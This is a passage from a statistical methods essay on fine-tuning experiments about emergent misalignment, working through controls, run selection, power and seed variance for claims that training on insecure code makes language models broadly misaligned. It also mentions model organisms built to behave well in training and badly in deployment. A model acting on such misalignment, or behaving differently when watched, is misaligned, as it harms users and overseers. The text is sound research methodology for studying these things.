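The existence argument also needs a control, because the usual tests can mistake lost capability for misalignment, as Domingues and colleagues warn. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on two innocuous but odd datasets, one of unpopular aesthetic preferences and one with scatological themes. The judge classified 5.88% and 4.52% of the coherent answers as misaligned, so a rate of 5% after training on harmful data could mean very little. The same *Nature* referee noted that on the questions Betley and colleagues had preregistered, every model except GPT-4o was misaligned about 3% of the time or less. Betley and colleagues responded with much higher rates for GPT-4.1, but interpreting a rate of 3% still requires a control trained from the same model and tested on the same questions.

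The most informative control in "Emergent Misalignment" used the same insecure code as the main experiment, but the user requests explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. The model trained on this data did not become broadly misaligned. Since the code was identical, damage from learning to write it can't easily explain the misalignment in the main experiment.

But once a control is added, the claim is that harmful data can produce a model that harmless data would not. The second half of that claim covers all harmless runs, so one control run can't establish it. If the data made no difference, a single treated run would score higher than all k control runs by luck one time in k + 1, so a test based on ranks alone would need 19 control runs to reach the 5% level. A very large gap in scores can make most of those runs unnecessary, but a modest gap can't. The existence argument therefore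 reduces the number of runs needed mainly in the treated arm.

One example also gives little information about frequency. If a researcher trains a single model and it turns out misaligned, the result rules out only a misalignment rate below 5%, at the usual 5% significance level. The true rate could be 6% or 100%. An example from one dataset also can't settle a referee's other question, which was whether the effect was fundamental to how language models learn, a quirk of code or an artefact of that dataset.

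### Runs chosen for their results

Even that weak lower limit no longer holds if researchers chose the run because it showed the effect. Suppose 5% of a recipe's runs produce a misaligned model. A team that trains twenty models then has a 64% chance of getting at least one that is misaligned. If the team reports only its most striking model, readers will think the effect is far more common than it is. If it instead reports all twenty runs, and only one produced a misaligned model, the result rules out only rates of misalignment below about 0.3%.

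A model selected as the most misaligned of several runs is still misaligned, so it still shows that the recipe can produce a misaligned model. However, comparing it with a control may be misleading. If the two recipes are equivalent, the worst of ten treated runs will have a higher misalignment rate than a single control run 91% of the time. Sampling new answers from the selected model would correct a score that was high because of chance in the original sample, but it would not correct for having picked the most misaligned run.

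Choosing the questions after seeing the answers has a similar effect. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions behind the 20% figure because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 preregistered questions, the rate was 6%. A 6% rate still shows that emergent misalignment exists, but taking 20% as the typical rate would overstate it about threefold.

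Machine-learning papers often compare the best run from each arm, but this can still produce many false positives. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, trained 100,000 copies of the same neural network for each of seven language-processing tasks, changing only the random numbers. They then split the copies at random into two groups and treated the groups as different methods. A standard test at the 5% level, applied to one run from each group, found a significant difference in 11% to 34% of pairs, depending on the task. When they instead compared the best of 50 runs from each group, chosen on separate development data, the false positive rate was still 9% to 29%. For one task they tried different numbers of runs, and the rate stopped falling after about 40 or 50.

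A paper can avoid most of this by stating how many runs the researchers trained, including failed ones, and how they chose the runs it describes.

### "This recipe raises misalignment on average"

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, define the target of such a claim as an average over seeds. In the notation above, a recipe's average rate is θ = E[p(S)], where S is a randomly chosen seed, and the effect of harmful data is δ = θ − θ₀. The estimate of θ from n runs is the mean of their measured rates.

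An estimate from a single training run (n = 1) isn't biased, provided nobody chose the run for its result. But the researcher can't tell how far off it might be, because the usual estimate of the variance across runs divides by n − 1, which is zero.

Sellam and colleagues worked with BERT, an early Google language model that most researchers knew only through a few published sets of weights. They pretrained it 25 times, using about 1,700 hours of specialized chip time per run, and released all 25 models so that others could study the training procedure as well as a single model it produced. They also devised an analysis method, the Multi-Bootstrap, which resamples both the seeds and the test items, so the spread of the results reflects chance variation in both. With only one seed, the method would draw that seed every time, and the interval would reflect only variation in the test items,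 like the intervals in EMERGE.

There is a reasonable case for single-run comparisons. Dietterich found that one of them, McNemar's test, had an acceptable false positive rate in his experiments, and he recommended it for algorithms that are impractical to run more than once. The test uses only the items on which the two models disagree to check whether one model is wrong more often. But he said researchers should use it only if they believe that the choice of training set and the algorithm's randomness matter little. Reimers and Gurevych's networks did not meet that condition, which is probably why their false positive rates were so high. A fine-tuning study with one run per arm depends on the same condition and should give some reason to believe it holds.

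### "This recipe does not cause misalignment"

A single run gives the weakest support for a negative claim, such as that a training recipe cannot produce a misaligned model. One misaligned model would disprove that claim, but one well-behaved model shows only that the recipe can produce a well-behaved one.

If a tester examines n independent cases and finds no failures, the rule of three puts the upper 95% limit on the true failure rate at about 3/n. If the true rate were p, the chance of finding no failures would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n once n is more than about 30.

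| Cases examined, with no failures | Upper 95% limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The cases can be answers or runs. If a researcher draws 10,000 answers from one model and finds none misaligned, the bottom row applies to that model, and its rate on such prompts is probably below 0.03%. But the researcher has examined only one run of the training recipe, so the top row applies to the recipe, and up to 95% of its runs could still produce misaligned models. The 10,000 answers are therefore excellent evidence that misalignment is rare in this model, but almost no evidence that it is rare across runs.

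Nine thousand clean answers from one model put its misalignment rate below about 0.03%. If the 9,000 answers come instead from 30 runs, with 300 from each, the limit for any one model is much looser, about 1%. But they also show that probably no more than a tenth of the recipe's runs produce a model with a rate above 1%. A company that sells fine-tuning to customers would learn far more from the 30 runs.

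Three of the twelve open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested showed a significant effect with one of two seeds but not the other, so a researcher who trained only the seed without the effect would have reported a null result. Null results are better supported for the models that showed no effect with either seed, but two runs without the effect are still consistent with a recipe that produces it in as many as 78% of runs.

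A claim of no effect should also name the smallest effect that would matter and show that the data exclude it, using an interval that accounts for variation between runs. The same applies to claims that a safety technique works. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* imagines building many models that behave well in training and badly in deployment, then trying to train the bad behaviour away. Success with all of them would be evidence that such failures are unlikely in practice, but success with only one would be weak evidence.

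### Matching evidence to the claim

Gupta and colleagues want researchers to state what kind of evidence they have. They distinguish three levels:

- Behavioural evidence establishes that a model does something at a certain rate, in a stated setting and with a stated method of scoring.
- Functional evidence establishes that the behaviour reliably has a harmful effect, such as misleading people, in a plausible use of the model.
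- Causal-mechanistic evidence establishes why the behaviour happens, through interventions and tests of other explanations.

Not every study has to reach every level. Gupta and colleagues think behavioural evidence can be enough to justify monitoring a model or disclosing a flaw, but a safety case that must hold up in new conditions needs causal evidence.

The claim that one model misbehaves at rate p fits their definition of behavioural evidence. "Training on insecure code causes misalignment" belongs at the causal level, since they count a training signal as a possible cause. A controlled fine-tuning experiment is the right kind of intervention for that claim, but the levels don't set a number of repetitions. Their separate recommendation is to do enough runs to support the claimed effect and its scope, with authors responsible for justifying the number.

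That is the right demand, but a study could meet every sample-size item on Gupta and colleagues' checklist with only one training run per arm. Their example of good practice is a study that used more than 10,000 trials to detect rare events. The checklist includes the number of "independent trials", which they explain as generations and judge samples, and it mentions random seeds only alongside temperature, as sampling settings. It would be stronger with a separate line for the number of training runs.

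Some people object on precautionary grounds that Gupta and colleagues ask for too much evidence. If missing a real danger would be catastrophic, waiting for strong evidence may be reckless, and calls for more evidence have delayed action on tobacco, ozone-depleting chemicals and fossil fuels. Gupta and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify action, including outside evaluation and incident reporting, but they object to describing uncertain findings as settled. A developer can therefore suspend a fine-tuning service after one alarming run without claiming to know how often such runs occur. However, precaution gives no reason to relax after one clean run.

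Another objection is that strict standards could stifle exploration. Gupta and colleagues agree that exploratory studies are valuable and ask only that researchers label them as such and keep their claims tentative. A single fine-tuning run can show, with little compute, whether an idea deserves more work. If the result looks interesting, the researcher can fix the number of new seeds and the test in advance, train the new runs and leave the original out of the confirmatory analysis. Including the original would bias the estimate upwards, because its striking result prompted the follow-up.

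## How much power samples and runs each add

Suppose, for illustration, that a recipe's true misalignment rate, averaged over seeds, is 20%, and that the true rates of individual runs have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Most runs would then have a rate between 10% and 30%, so even a perfect measurement of one model could easily differ from the recipe's average by 5 points.

### The variance of an arm's mean

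A researcher trains R runs with different seeds, draws m samples from each, and averages the R measured rates. The true rate of run r is p_r = θ + a_r, where θ is the recipe's average rate and a_r is the run's chance deviation from that average. Over all seeds, a_r averages zero and has variance σ_b², the between-run variance.

The measured rate of one run misses θ by a_r plus a sampling error. The sampling error has variance σ_w²/m, where σ_w² is the within-run variance, the average of p(1 − p) over runs. The two errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and averaging R independent runs divides the total by R:

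Variance of the arm's mean = σ_b²/R + σ_w²/(Rm)

More samples per run shrink only the second term, while more runs shrink both.

In the example, the between-run variance σ_b² is 0.05² = 0.0025. A single sample from a randomly chosen run is misaligned with probability 0.2, so the total variance among samples is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which leaves 0.1575 within runs. With one run and 10,000 samples, the standard error of the mean is √(0.0025 + 0.1575/10,000) = 0.0502, or 5.02 percentage points. Infinitely many samples would reduce it to 5.00 points.

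Image generators show the same split in real data. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports on 25 training runs of one recipe, each scored on ten separate sets of generated images. The score, FID, measures how far generated images are from real ones. Its standard deviation was 0.438 between runs and 0.137 between sets of images from the same run. Ten times as many images would cut the standard deviation between sets by a factor of about 3.2 but would not change the standard deviation between runs.

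### What 10,000 samples are worth

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between runs:

ρ = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²) = 0.0025/0.16 ≈ 0.016

It is also the correlation between two samples from the same run. A correlation of 0.016 looks negligible, but each sample shares it with all m − 1 others from its run. Substituting ρ into the variance formula gives

Variance of the arm's mean = (0.16/Rm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

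The first factor is the variance that Rm independent samples would have. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which is how many times larger clustering makes that variance. Medical researchers use the same arithmetic to plan trials that assign whole villages, schools or clinics to a treatment. *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters* (Copas and Hooper, 2021) defines the effective sample size as the actual number of measurements divided by the design effect, which here is Rm/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. As m grows, this approaches R/ρ. In the example, 1/ρ is 64, so no run can be worth more than 64 independent samples.

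| Runs | Samples per run | Standard error (points) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6.4 | 39 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.2 | 60 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 5.0 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.6 | 602 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.6 | 3,926 |

The last three rows all use 10,000 samples. In the first row, 100 samples from one run provide more than half of the information about the recipe that any number of samples from that run could provide.

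### False positives with one run per arm

Suppose both arms use this same recipe, so there is no true difference between them. Each arm has one training run, and we compare the two runs with a standard test that treats every sample as independent.

With 10,000 samples per arm, the test's standard error for the difference is √(2 × 0.1575/10,000), or 0.56 points, so any gap above 1.1 points (1.96 standard errors) counts as significant. But the two runs also differ by chance, and the actual standard deviation of the gap between them is √(2 × 0.002516), or 7.1 points. If run rates follow a normal distribution, a gap with that spread exceeds 1.1 points 88% of the time.

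| Samples per arm | Gap the test calls significant (points) | True standard deviation of the gap (points) | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 7.3 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 7.1 | 88% |

From 100 samples to 10,000, the bar for significance falls tenfold while the true spread of the gap hardly moves.

### Why one run per arm can't reveal the between-run variance

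With one run per arm, a researcher can't correct the test by estimating σ_b from the data. The measured gap is the sum of the treatment effect, the difference in luck between the two runs, and sampling error, and more samples can remove only the sampling error. Even without sampling error, a 6-point increase could come from a treatment that raises the rate by 6 points with no difference in luck, a treatment with no effect and a 6-point difference in luck, or a treatment that lowers the rate by 2 points and an 8-point difference in luck.

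Splitting the samples into batches doesn't help either. Ten batches of 1,000 answers from one model would differ by a little over a point. That difference reflects only sampling error, because all ten batches come from the same training run.

Medical researchers make the same mistake. A trial in Thailand tested a therapy for older adults with depression by giving it to 41 patients at one hospital and comparing them with 41 patients at another. Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues (2023), in *Only one cluster per condition is an invalid design*, pointed out that this leaves zero degrees of freedom for testing the therapy. Degrees of freedom count the independent pieces of information available for estimating a variance, and one hospital per condition gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. They recommended relabelling the trial as a quasi-experiment and reading its results as associations.

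### What two, three and five runs can detect

With at least two runs per arm, the differences between runs of the same recipe give an estimate of their variance. The simplest valid test reduces each run to its measured rate and computes

t = (difference between the arms' means)/(s√(2/R))

where s is the standard deviation of run rates within arms, pooled over both arms. This s already includes sampling error, so the researcher doesn't have to add it separately.

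Because s is estimated from very few runs, it is often far too small by chance, and the test uses a higher threshold to compensate. With many runs, t has to exceed 1.96 for significance at the 5% level. With two runs per arm, there are two degrees of freedom and the threshold is 4.30.

The power calculation also has to allow for the uncertainty in s, so it uses the noncentral t distribution, which describes how t varies when the effect is real. With two runs per arm, the true effect has to be 5.65 standard errors for 80% power. The table gives the smallest detectable effects in the example, assuming that both arms vary equally between runs and that run rates are roughly normal.

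| Runs per arm | Degrees of freedom | Threshold for t | Smallest effect detectable at 80% power, 100 samples per run | Same, 1,000 samples per run | Same, 10,000 samples per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4.30 | 36 points | 29 points | 28 points |
| 3 | 4 | 2.78 | 20 points | 16 points | 15 points |
| 5 | 8 | 2.31 | 13 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| 10 | 18 | 2.10 | 8.5 points | 6.8 points | 6.6 points |

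Going from two runs to three increases power far more than going from 1,000 samples per run to 10,000. Krishnamachari suggests ten seeds as a practical minimum, which in this example would be enough to detect an effect of about 7 points.

Many sample-size formulas skip the t correction. The usual one is R = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ², where δ is the effect to detect and σ is the standard deviation between runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to post-training with reinforcement learning, uses this formula and gets 16, 44 and 99 seeds per arm for gains of 5, 3 and 2 points. Those numbers correspond to a σ of 5 points, as in the example here. The t correction adds only one run to each, but it matters much more when there are very few runs. With two runs per arm, the uncorrected formula gives a detectable effect of 14 points, half the correct figure. *What Broke & Why* also warns against using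 the variation among prompts for σ, since only the spread between independent runs can be used to work out how many seeds a claim needs.

Before the t correction, the minimum number of runs per arm is ρ times the number of independent samples per arm that the effect would require. A 5-point effect in the example would require about 1,005 independent samples, and 1,005/64 is 15.7, so each arm needs at least 16 runs. With fewer runs, no number of samples will reach 80% power.

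*Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) applied this check to a trial of breastfeeding support that had 20 midwifery teams per arm and could recruit any number of mothers. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would have required 385 mothers per arm if their outcomes were independent. With a ρ of 0.005, two teams per arm would have passed the check. With a ρ of 0.07, the product of 385 and ρ is 27, so 20 teams were too few, and the smallest rise the trial could have detected was 12 percentage points. Earlier trials had reported values of ρ across that whole range, so it was uncertain whether the trial was feasible.

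### How to divide a budget between runs and samples

Let c be the cost of training one run and s the cost of generating and judging one sample. An arm of R runs then costs R(c + sm), and a budget of B pays for R = B/(c + sm) runs. Substituting this into the variance formula gives

Variance of the arm's mean = (c + sm)(σ_b² + σ_w²/m)/B

When the brackets are multiplied out, only two terms depend on m. One, smσ_b², rises with m, and the other, cσ_w²/m, falls. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives the best number of samples per run:

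m* = √((c/s) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

The best number of samples per run, m, does not depend on the budget, so a team with more money should train more runs and keep m the same. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* checks the formula on a medical study in which each patient costs 60 units and each measurement costs 10. The formula gives 3.74 measurements per patient. Calculating the cost of each design directly shows that four measurements per patient is cheapest, at 8,400 units compared with 12,180 for one.

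For a small open model at the prices quoted earlier, a training run costs as much as about 4,400 samples, excluding judging. With (1 − ρ)/ρ = 63, the number of samples per run that minimizes variance for a fixed budget is √(4,400 × 63), or about 530. Using anywhere from 250 to 1,000 raises the variance by less than 6%, while using 10,000 raises it to 2.6 times the minimum. If judging doubled the cost of each sample, the best number would fall to about 370.

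One run with 10,000 samples costs as much as 14,400 answers. The same money would pay for three runs with 400 samples each, which would cut the standard error from 5.0 points to 3.1 and allow an estimate of the between-run variance. The 10,000-sample design makes more sense if runs are very expensive or barely differ. If the between-run standard deviation were 1 point instead of 5, the best number of samples per run would be about 2,650.

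The arms can have different numbers of runs. Copas and Hooper show that the most efficient design allocates clusters (here, runs) in proportion to each arm's between-cluster standard deviation. If that standard deviation were 5 points for harmful-data runs and 1 point for harmless ones, the best split of twelve runs would be ten and two. This would reduce the standard error of the difference from 2.1 points, with six runs per arm, to 1.7. But two control runs are weak evidence that controls hardly vary, and Copas and Hooper advise keeping enough clusters in each arm for the planned analysis.

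### Do very large effects need fewer runs?

Many fine-tuning studies use one run per arm because the effect looks too large to be luck. This reasoning can be sound, depending on how much results vary between runs. If the between-run standard deviation were known to be 5 points, a gap of 13.9 points between two single runs would be significant, and a 20-point gap would be well above that threshold. But if the standard deviation were above 7.2 points, the 20-point gap would not be significant.

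But the conclusion then depends on a variance from outside the experiment and on how well that variance was estimated. The gap would have to reach 19.6 points if the 5 points came from five earlier runs of a similar recipe, and 90 points if they came from two.

A single control run at 0% can't establish that the recipe has no between-run variance, because other runs of the same recipe might misbehave. Suppose half of all runs end up at 20% and half at 0%, regardless of the training data. An experiment with one run per arm would then show the harmful data at 20% and the harmless data at 0% a quarter of the time.

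Fixing a threshold in advance limits the chance of a misleading result, whatever the distribution of run rates. Say the threshold is 10%, and let q be the chance that a run exceeds it if the data make no difference. The chance that all R harmful-data runs land above the threshold and all R controls below it is then qᴿ(1 − q)ᴿ, which is greatest when q is one half. That maximum is 25% with one run per arm, 6.3% with two, and 1.6% with three. So if the effect is large and consistent, three runs per arm can provide strong evidence without any assumption about the shape of the distribution. If only one harmful-data run is possible and it lands above the threshold, seven controls below it would bring the maximum to just under 5%.

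This is less strict than some textbook advice. *Randomised and non-randomised studies*, a guide to evaluating public health programmes, says that the p-value cannot fall below 0.05 with fewer than four clusters per arm. That is true of tests that use only the ranking of the clusters. Three treated and three control runs can be ordered in 20 equally likely ways, so even perfect separation gives a two-sided p-value of 10%. A t-test can give a lower p-value because it assumes a normal distribution, and the threshold test can do so because the researcher commits to a number beforehand.

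A low-variance control doesn't necessarily make the t-test more powerful. If the control arm doesn't vary at all, the variance of the difference between arms halves, but only the treated runs contribute degrees of freedom. With three runs per arm, the smallest detectable effect is then about 16 points, slightly larger than the 15 points when both arms vary equally.

Large effects can also come from a few extreme runs, which small experiments tend to miss. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, warn that if a small fraction of runs fail outright, five runs per method will often include no failures. If one run in twenty fails, there is a 77% chance that none of the five will. Knopov and Shvai advise looking at the individual run values before averaging them, and estimating the failure rate separately.

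### Does using the same seed in both arms remove training noise?

If both arms use seed s, the difference between their true rates is p_A(s) − p_B(s). Over all seeds, its variance is

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2Cov(p_A, p_B)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the between-run variances of the two arms. The covariance is positive if seeds that give a high rate in one arm also tend to give a high rate in the other. If the arms have equal variances and the correlation between them across seeds is κ, the expression simplifies to 2σ_b²(1 − κ).

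A shared seed removes all the training noise only if κ is 1, meaning that the treatment shifts every seed's rate by the same amount. Sharing has no effect if κ is zero and adds noise if κ is negative. The noise that remains is the variation in the treatment effect from seed to seed, which you can't estimate from a single pair of runs. EMERGE's seed-matched controls have this limitation because there is only one pair per cell.

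Even a high correlation leaves a lot of noise when there are many samples. In the worked example with 10,000 samples per arm and no average difference between the recipes, a κ of 0.5 lowers the false positive rate from 88% to 83%, and a κ of 0.9 lowers it to 63%.

With several pairs of runs, sharing seeds within each pair can make a comparison much more precise. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, compared two learned tax policies in a simulated economy of 100 households, using 22 shared seeds. Outcomes under the two policies had correlations of 0.68 to 0.99. For one training objective, the new policy lowered a standard measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% interval was −0.052 to −0.027 with paired seeds and −0.097 to 0.018 when the analysis ignored the pairing. Sharma suggests that the seed determines which of a few tax regimes the learning settles into,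 and that the policy change only adjusts outcomes within that regime.

Other kinds of training may not behave this way. Knopov and Shvai report same-seed correlations from −0.51 to +0.80 across six comparisons between training methods for image classifiers and BERT models. Most of these correlations come from five or ten pairs, and only one (0.48, from 25 pairs) is clearly different from zero.

Sharing only part of the randomness between arms may reduce noise very little. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured how much the final loss (the error that training minimizes) of a 300-million-parameter language model varied between runs. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, and 0.0072 when only the data order changed. These figures are rough, with five models per condition, but either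 source alone seems to produce nearly as much variation as both together. A study that gives both arms the same starting adapter but lets the data order differ could therefore keep most of its noise.

Pairing also reduces the degrees of freedom from 2(R − 1) to R − 1, where R is the number of pairs. With three runs per arm, this raises the threshold for t from 2.78 to 4.30. In the example, κ must exceed about 0.56 for three pairs to have more power than three independent runs per arm, and about 0.28 for five pairs to have more power than five independent runs. Choosing between the two analyses after seeing the results would inflate the false positive rate, so researchers should plan for pairs from the start and check that the correlation is high enough to justify pairing.

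### Prompts as a second source of variance

Samples belong to runs, but prompts cut across them, because every run usually answers the same prompts. Statisticians call such factors crossed. If R runs each answer Q prompts k times, the variance of the arm's mean for a claim about prompts in general has four parts:

σ_run²/R + σ_prompt²/Q + σ_run×prompt²/(RQ) + σ_draw²/(RQk)

The second part arises because some prompts draw out more misalignment from every run, and the third because individual runs are especially prone to misalignment on particular prompts. Extra samples reduce only the fourth part, and the second stays the same however many runs are added.

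When two arms answer the same prompts, anything that makes a prompt harder for both cancels out of the difference, but variation in the treatment effect from prompt to prompt remains. If the effect varied across prompts with a standard deviation of 15 points, eight prompts would leave a standard error of 5.3 points even with infinitely many runs, and 48 prompts would leave 2.2. This error from sampling prompts doesn't apply to a claim about those eight prompts alone.

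In one of Miller's examples, two models with partly correlated scores answer 198 questions. Going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference between the models from 13.2 points to 7.5. By his formula, infinitely many answers would only reduce it to about 6.6, because the variance from the choice of questions would remain.

Questions can come in clusters too, such as several questions about one passage. Miller's clustered standard error sums the deviations from the overall mean within each cluster, squares each sum, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the total number of questions. Deviations in the same direction within a cluster make the standard error larger. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the naive one was 0.44.

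Researchers can treat repeated answers to one prompt as a cluster, but this doesn't solve the problem of too few runs. Miller's framework treats the questions as a random sample and the two models as fixed, so it shows whether these two models would still differ on new questions. Making each run a cluster doesn't work when an arm has only one run. All of that arm's data then fall into a single cluster, and because deviations from the mean sum to zero, the formula gives a standard error of practically zero when the uncertainty is greatest.

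Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured the separate sources of variation in a small navigation task, comparing an agent with memory to one without. Each agent was trained on the same 30 seeds and tested three extra times on 64 maps, which correspond to prompts. Detecting a 5-point difference in success rate would take 43 paired seeds with one evaluation each, or 36 with three. Estimating the average difference to within ±5 points took 21 seeds for the fixed maps, but would take 178 for a claim about new maps. Adding maps would be a far more efficient way to reach that precision for new maps.

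Evaluation noise mattered more when Reveron-Fonseca reduced each run to a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent had learned the task. It accounted for 76% of the variance in that verdict, and evaluating each run three times instead of once cut the number of seeds needed to detect a 10-point difference from 93 to 46. A study that counts how many runs "became misaligned" could have the same weakness if many of them fall near the cut-off, and extra samples per run would then be useful.

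### How many runs it takes to show that two recipes are equivalent

Safety researchers often claim that a change makes no practical difference, for example that filtering the data leaves a model as well behaved as before. They can support such a claim with an equivalence test. They choose a margin (the largest difference that wouldn't matter) in advance, and claim equivalence only if a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin.

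Knopov and Shvai apply this test with training runs as the units. Their model has the same two levels as above, a between-run variance and an item-level variance from the choice of test items. If each run had its own fresh test set, the two variances would add. Usually all runs share one test set, so the spread of the measured run scores already includes all the variance that matters for a claim about that test set. Adding an item-level variance would count some noise that sharing the test set has removed. For one of their collections of BERT models, it would have raised the required number of runs from 5 to 20. However, the claim applies only to that test set, because the run scores won't show whether one method happens to suit those particular items.

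Another simulation followed the common practice of resampling test items while keeping the trained models fixed. When runs varied by 0.01, the 95% intervals contained the true difference between methods only about 53% of the time. Adding more runs didn't help, because it only made the intervals narrower.

For two methods that are truly identical, the number of runs per method is approximately

R = 2τ²(1.645 + 1.282)²/δ²

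where δ is now the margin and τ is the standard deviation of measured run scores. The constants are for a 5% error rate and 80% power.

The first case study compares two ways of training an image model to recognize unfamiliar images. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a familiar one. An earlier study by Knopov had trained each method twice and got scores of 0.700 and 0.705 for one and 0.700 and 0.716 for the other. The averages differ by less than 0.006, but the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043. This was almost four times as wide as the ±0.01 range it had to fit inside to show equivalence.

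That failure was nearly inevitable, because with τ at 0.008, two runs per method would show equivalence only about 3% of the time even if the methods were identical. The formula gives 11 runs per method, or 12 with the t correction, and in simulation 12 runs succeeded 81% of the time. If the true difference were the 0.006 that Knopov observed, about 42 runs per method would be needed. Halving the margin to 0.005 would roughly quadruple the number needed for identical methods, to 45.

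The figure of 12 is very uncertain because the estimate of τ comes from two runs per method. Knopov and Shvai calculate that the true requirement could be anything from 4 runs to thousands. They therefore recommend a pilot of 4 to 6 runs per method, followed by new runs for the actual test.

They tried this procedure on 1,000 small image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. With pilots of five runs per method, the full experiments succeeded 60% to 66% of the time instead of the intended 80%. Small pilots underestimate the variance more often than they overestimate it. About 60% of the time, a pilot of ten runs included none of the worst 5% of seeds. Using an upper confidence limit for the variance instead of the pilot's estimate raised the success rate to 78% to 80%, but required about 50% more runs.

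If misalignment rates have a between-run standard deviation of 5 points and each run has plenty of samples, then by the same formula it would take about 18 runs per arm to show that two identical recipes have rates within 5 points of each other. Showing that they are within 2 points would take about 108.

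## Why runs of the same recipe produce different models

The calculations above assumed a between-run standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Whether that is realistic depends on how much the random choices in a training run change the finished model.

### Sources of randomness

The seed fixes the adapter's starting values and the order of the training examples. One of the adapter's two thin matrices usually starts with random values and the other with zeros, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. Many recipes also use dropout, which sets a random fraction of the model's internal values to zero at each step so that the model can't rely too heavily on any of them.

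Hoque and Hossain (2026) list the same three sources for their fine-tuning runs in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*. They chose the training examples separately, so changing the seed did not change which examples the model saw. Training a model on its own answers adds another source of variation, because the answers it happens to sample become training data.

Fixing the seed doesn't always make two runs identical. Computers round as they add, so the sum of many numbers depends slightly on the order of addition, and a GPU adding thousands of numbers in parallel may not use the same order twice. These rounding differences also affect finished models. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, gave an unchanged Qwen3-8B the same 200 mathematics problems twice at temperature 0, where its answers should be identical. Sixteen answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse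 when 64 requests were in progress at once, compared with four when requests ran one at a time.

Rounding errors are tiny, but training can amplify them. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) multiplied a single weight of a small image classifier by 1.001 before training and changed nothing else. After 128 passes through the training data, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. Changing the numerical precision of the first training step had a similar effect.

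In long runs, it hardly matters which source of randomness varies. Jordan got a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.158 points by changing only the starting weights, and 0.160 by also changing the data order and the random alterations to the images. In runs of a single pass, varying any one source produced 25% to 40% less variation than varying all three. Fine-tuning is often even shorter. Schreiber and Goldstein used 43 steps, which is less than half of one pass in Jordan's set-up. But Jordan's networks started from random weights rather than pretrained ones, so the comparison is rough.

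Jordan also found that changing only the first batch of data makes two runs differ about as much as changing the seed does. When a study compares harmful with harmless training data, its two arms differ in every batch, so giving them the same seed may do little to reduce the random differences between them, at least in long runs.

### Underspecification

Small differences early in training can matter because runs often end up at different solutions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data.

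The equation x + y = 10 is underspecified in the same way. Both (3, 7) and (5, 5) solve it, but they give different values of x − y. In training, the seed helps determine which solution the model reaches, and inputs unlike the training data can reveal which one it was.

Underspecification leads runs of one recipe to fail in different ways. A more familiar kind of failure occurs when the training data reward the wrong thing. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink did predict cancer in the training images, so training favored using it in every run, and every run should fail in the same way without it.

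D'Amour and colleagues trained a standard image classifier 50 times with different seeds. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. They also fine-tuned a larger pretrained model 30 times, varying the seed and the type of random starting values. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.09 points on ordinary images and 1.9 points on low-contrast ones. A model's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the corrupted ones.

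Alignment tests mostly use inputs unlike the training data. For example, researchers train a model on insecure code and then ask what it would wish for if it had one wish. Domingues and colleagues' definition of emergent misalignment requires prompts from outside the training domain. Training on insecure code directly rewards writing it, but puts little constraint on how the model replies to a user who is fed up with her husband. Models from two runs could therefore write equally insecure code and reply to her quite differently. But if pretraining strongly favours one of the available solutions, every seed may lead to it, so researchers have to measure the actual spread by repeating runs.

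### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs used the same pretrained weights and examples, and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting values of a small classifier on top of BERT. On new sentence pairs from the same collection, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

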